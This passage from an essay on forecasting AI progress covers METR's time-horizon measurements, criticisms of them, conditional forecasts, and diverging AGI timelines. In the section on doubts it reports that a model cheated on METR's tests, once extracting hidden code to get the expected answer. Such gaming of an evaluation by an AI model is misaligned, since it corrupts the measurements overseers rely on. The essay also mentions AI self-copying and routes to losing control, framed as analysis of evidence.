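A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human professionals two hours. The agent usually finishes faster than they do. The success rate is an average, and it varies widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were new to each task, so they worked more slowly than someone who already knew the project would. METR also chose self-contained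 tasks that a program can score, and it found that agents do worse on messier work.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days, or six and a half months. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (95 per cent range 107 to 161). *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

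METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and few are close to that long. Suppose ten tasks take 16 hours each and *β* is 0.6, a plausible value. A model that solves six of them has an estimated horizon of about 26 hours, and one that solves seven has an estimated horizon of about 43. One lucky success therefore raises the estimate by about 17 hours, and both estimates depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond most of the data.

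METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months. The new collection includes much longer tasks. The models still fell short of people on work that needs judgement.

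These figures allow a rough test of extrapolation. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. Starting from GPT-5, a forecaster would have predicted about 9 hours for Astra using the 196-day doubling time, and about 18 using the 131-day one. Astra reached a work week, or 40 hours. Even the faster rate was too slow, although METR changed its tasks between the two releases, which may explain some of the difference. The slowdown predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared by November 2026.

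### Doubts about the measure

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They accept that the horizon has grown exponentially, but question what a given increase means. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their alternative curves, which allow for this, predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did.

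Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length in tasks longer than those METR has used. The task lengths are also partly guesswork, since 29 per cent of them rest on an expert's estimate instead of valid timed attempts. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because METR typically times about four attempts at a task, which would take a month of skilled work for a one-week task.

Models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

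The growth rate also depends on what researchers measure. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled about once a year, with estimates from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. Much of the rapid growth in METR's figures may therefore come from models learning to use long reasoning and tools.

The most serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's tests, and that the gap is growing. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that take four to eight. In March, the figures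 were 23 and 13 per cent.

Applying METR's formula to these percentages gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Even the October figure is far below a work week, so Naam is right about the level. But the increase implies a doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Naam finds much slower growth when he requires 80 per cent success, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If both trends continue, the benchmark horizon will reach a work year of 2,000 hours in about mid-2028, and the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks will reach it in late 2030. Both dates assume that a trend measured on tasks lasting hours will hold for tasks lasting months, which nobody has tested.

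### Treating a conditional as a forecast

Many claims about post-human futures have the form "if A happens, then B will follow". Armstrong and Sotala treat these as a separate type of prediction. Their example is Hanson, who by their summary argued in 1994 that if people build human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Someone can accept this argument and still think nobody will ever build such an AI.

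In *If and Then*, his 2007 critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described writers who introduce a technology as a mere possibility and then discuss its consequences as though they needed attention now. By the end, the reader is worrying about the consequences and has stopped asking whether the technology will exist. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which he considered a scarce resource.

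The arithmetic supports him. If an outcome requires five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

An outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. Arguments about AI often depend on several steps. *Why They Disagree*, which analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk, found a median of five premises behind each conclusion. In 76 per cent of cases, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, so a listener might forget to question it. Some of these premises are established facts, however, so an argument with five premises does not always have five uncertain steps.

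Multiplying the chances of each step can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Whatever got him over the first few hurdles was likely to help with the others, so they were not independent. If we know only that each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance by itself, the chance of all five could be anything from 0 to 80 per cent, depending on how they are connected. Multiplying the five chances to get 33 per cent is correct only if each 80 per cent already takes the earlier steps into account.

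An outcome may also have several routes to it. If three independent routes each have a 33 per cent chance, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. People might lose control of the future through feral software, through competition between companies or by handing it over deliberately, so showing that one route is unlikely doesn't show that losing control is unlikely. But these routes may depend on a shared condition, such as machines that can keep themselves running, in which case the 70 per cent figure is too high.

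In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to critics such as Nordmann that unlikely developments can still deserve attention. Whether one does depends on its probability, what is at stake, and the resources needed to prepare for it. By the same reasoning, someone can buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down.

### Calling something impossible because it is absent

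The opposite error is to assume that machines will never do something because they can't do it now. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen years.

Professional forecasters have made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. In 2021 the best language model solved about 7 per cent of MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions. Forecasters commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022 and 52 per cent by 2025. By June 2022 a Google model had reached 50 per cent.

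AI scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that its developer had helped to design.

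These cases show that a low score today is poor evidence of a low score next year, particularly once companies start working on a benchmark. They don't show that machines gain the general ability the test's designers meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 notes that its closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the complexity of the real world.

The absence of a technology is better evidence that it won't arrive soon when people have tried hard to build it for a long time and can say what is missing. Researchers have worked since the 1960s on robots that can handle ordinary objects, with strong commercial reasons to succeed, so their slow progress should lower expectations for next year. But it doesn't show that household robots are impossible. Only a conflict with physical law or mathematics could show that, and human bodies already show that a physical system can handle ordinary objects.

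### How far forecasts diverged in 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of the year. According to Naam, the group's leaders still expect this kind of change fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later median dates for artificial general intelligence, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction).

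Definitions explain part of the gap. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so its date depends on the most difficult occupation. *AI 2027* depends on the automation of AI research, which could happen years earlier. The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Combining that with the institute's estimate for 2050 gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then. At the other extreme, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that AGI may already have arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

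Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because people also draw opposite conclusions about the same scenario. In November 2026 Naam argued that real work inside AI companies was falling further behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the same month Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of it. He relied on an investigation in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam looked at the length of tasks that agents complete in practice, and Mowshowitz looked at the overall rate of progress. Both could be right for a while, if models that need a lot of supervision still speed up the people who supervise them.

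*Why They Disagree* suggests that people who disagree about whether AI threatens human existence differ more over causes and forecasts than over definitions. The paper used language models to compare thousands of pairs of conflicting arguments and find the points on which each pair differed.

| Type of disagreement | Share of basic disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
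| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could change minds on both points, though evidence about recovery might come too late. In the debate about AI companions, speakers more often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, a question that no measurement can settle.

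The speakers were guests on one podcast, and the method may understate the effect of definitions. If one guest predicts AGI in five years and another in thirty, a program may record a conflict even though the two mean different things by AGI. Asking forecasters what they would accept as proof that the event had happened often reveals the difference.

### A scale for claims

Claims about machines and their future differ in how much evidence supports them, and sorting them into four levels is enough for most purposes. The examples come from earlier parts of the debate.

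| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Someone has done it, and others can check | An AI system starts a working copy of itself on a machine that researchers provide |
| Measured trend | Repeated measurements of the same quantity show a consistent change | The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every few months |
| Physically possible, with no tested path | It conflicts with no known law, but nobody has completed the steps to it | A factory makes all its own parts from raw ore, including its chips |
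| Conjecture | The argument depends on something nobody has measured or knows how to test | Competition among copied minds eliminates consciousness |

A claim moves from speculation toward trend when somebody does part of what it describes. If a robot assembled a working copy of itself from finished parts, the self-copying factory would have a partly tested path. A series of factories with steadily rising closure would make it a measured trend. The conjecture about consciousness would move up if researchers found an accepted test for consciousness and could apply it to successive generations of competing software.

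New evidence can also move a claim to a weaker category. The A-Lab's claim to have made new materials looked like a demonstration until other chemists re-examined the measurements. A trend loses support when its measure stops working, as METR's did above 16 hours, or when it fails to predict new results. A design that seems physically possible is ruled out if someone finds a physical law that it breaks.

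The level applies to the exact wording of a claim. Researchers have demonstrated that AI can copy itself on a prepared machine, but not that it can survive on the open internet while people try to remove it, and "AI can copy itself" covers both. An argument with several steps ranks no higher than its weakest step, which in Moravec's case was the conjecture about how much computing a given ability needs.
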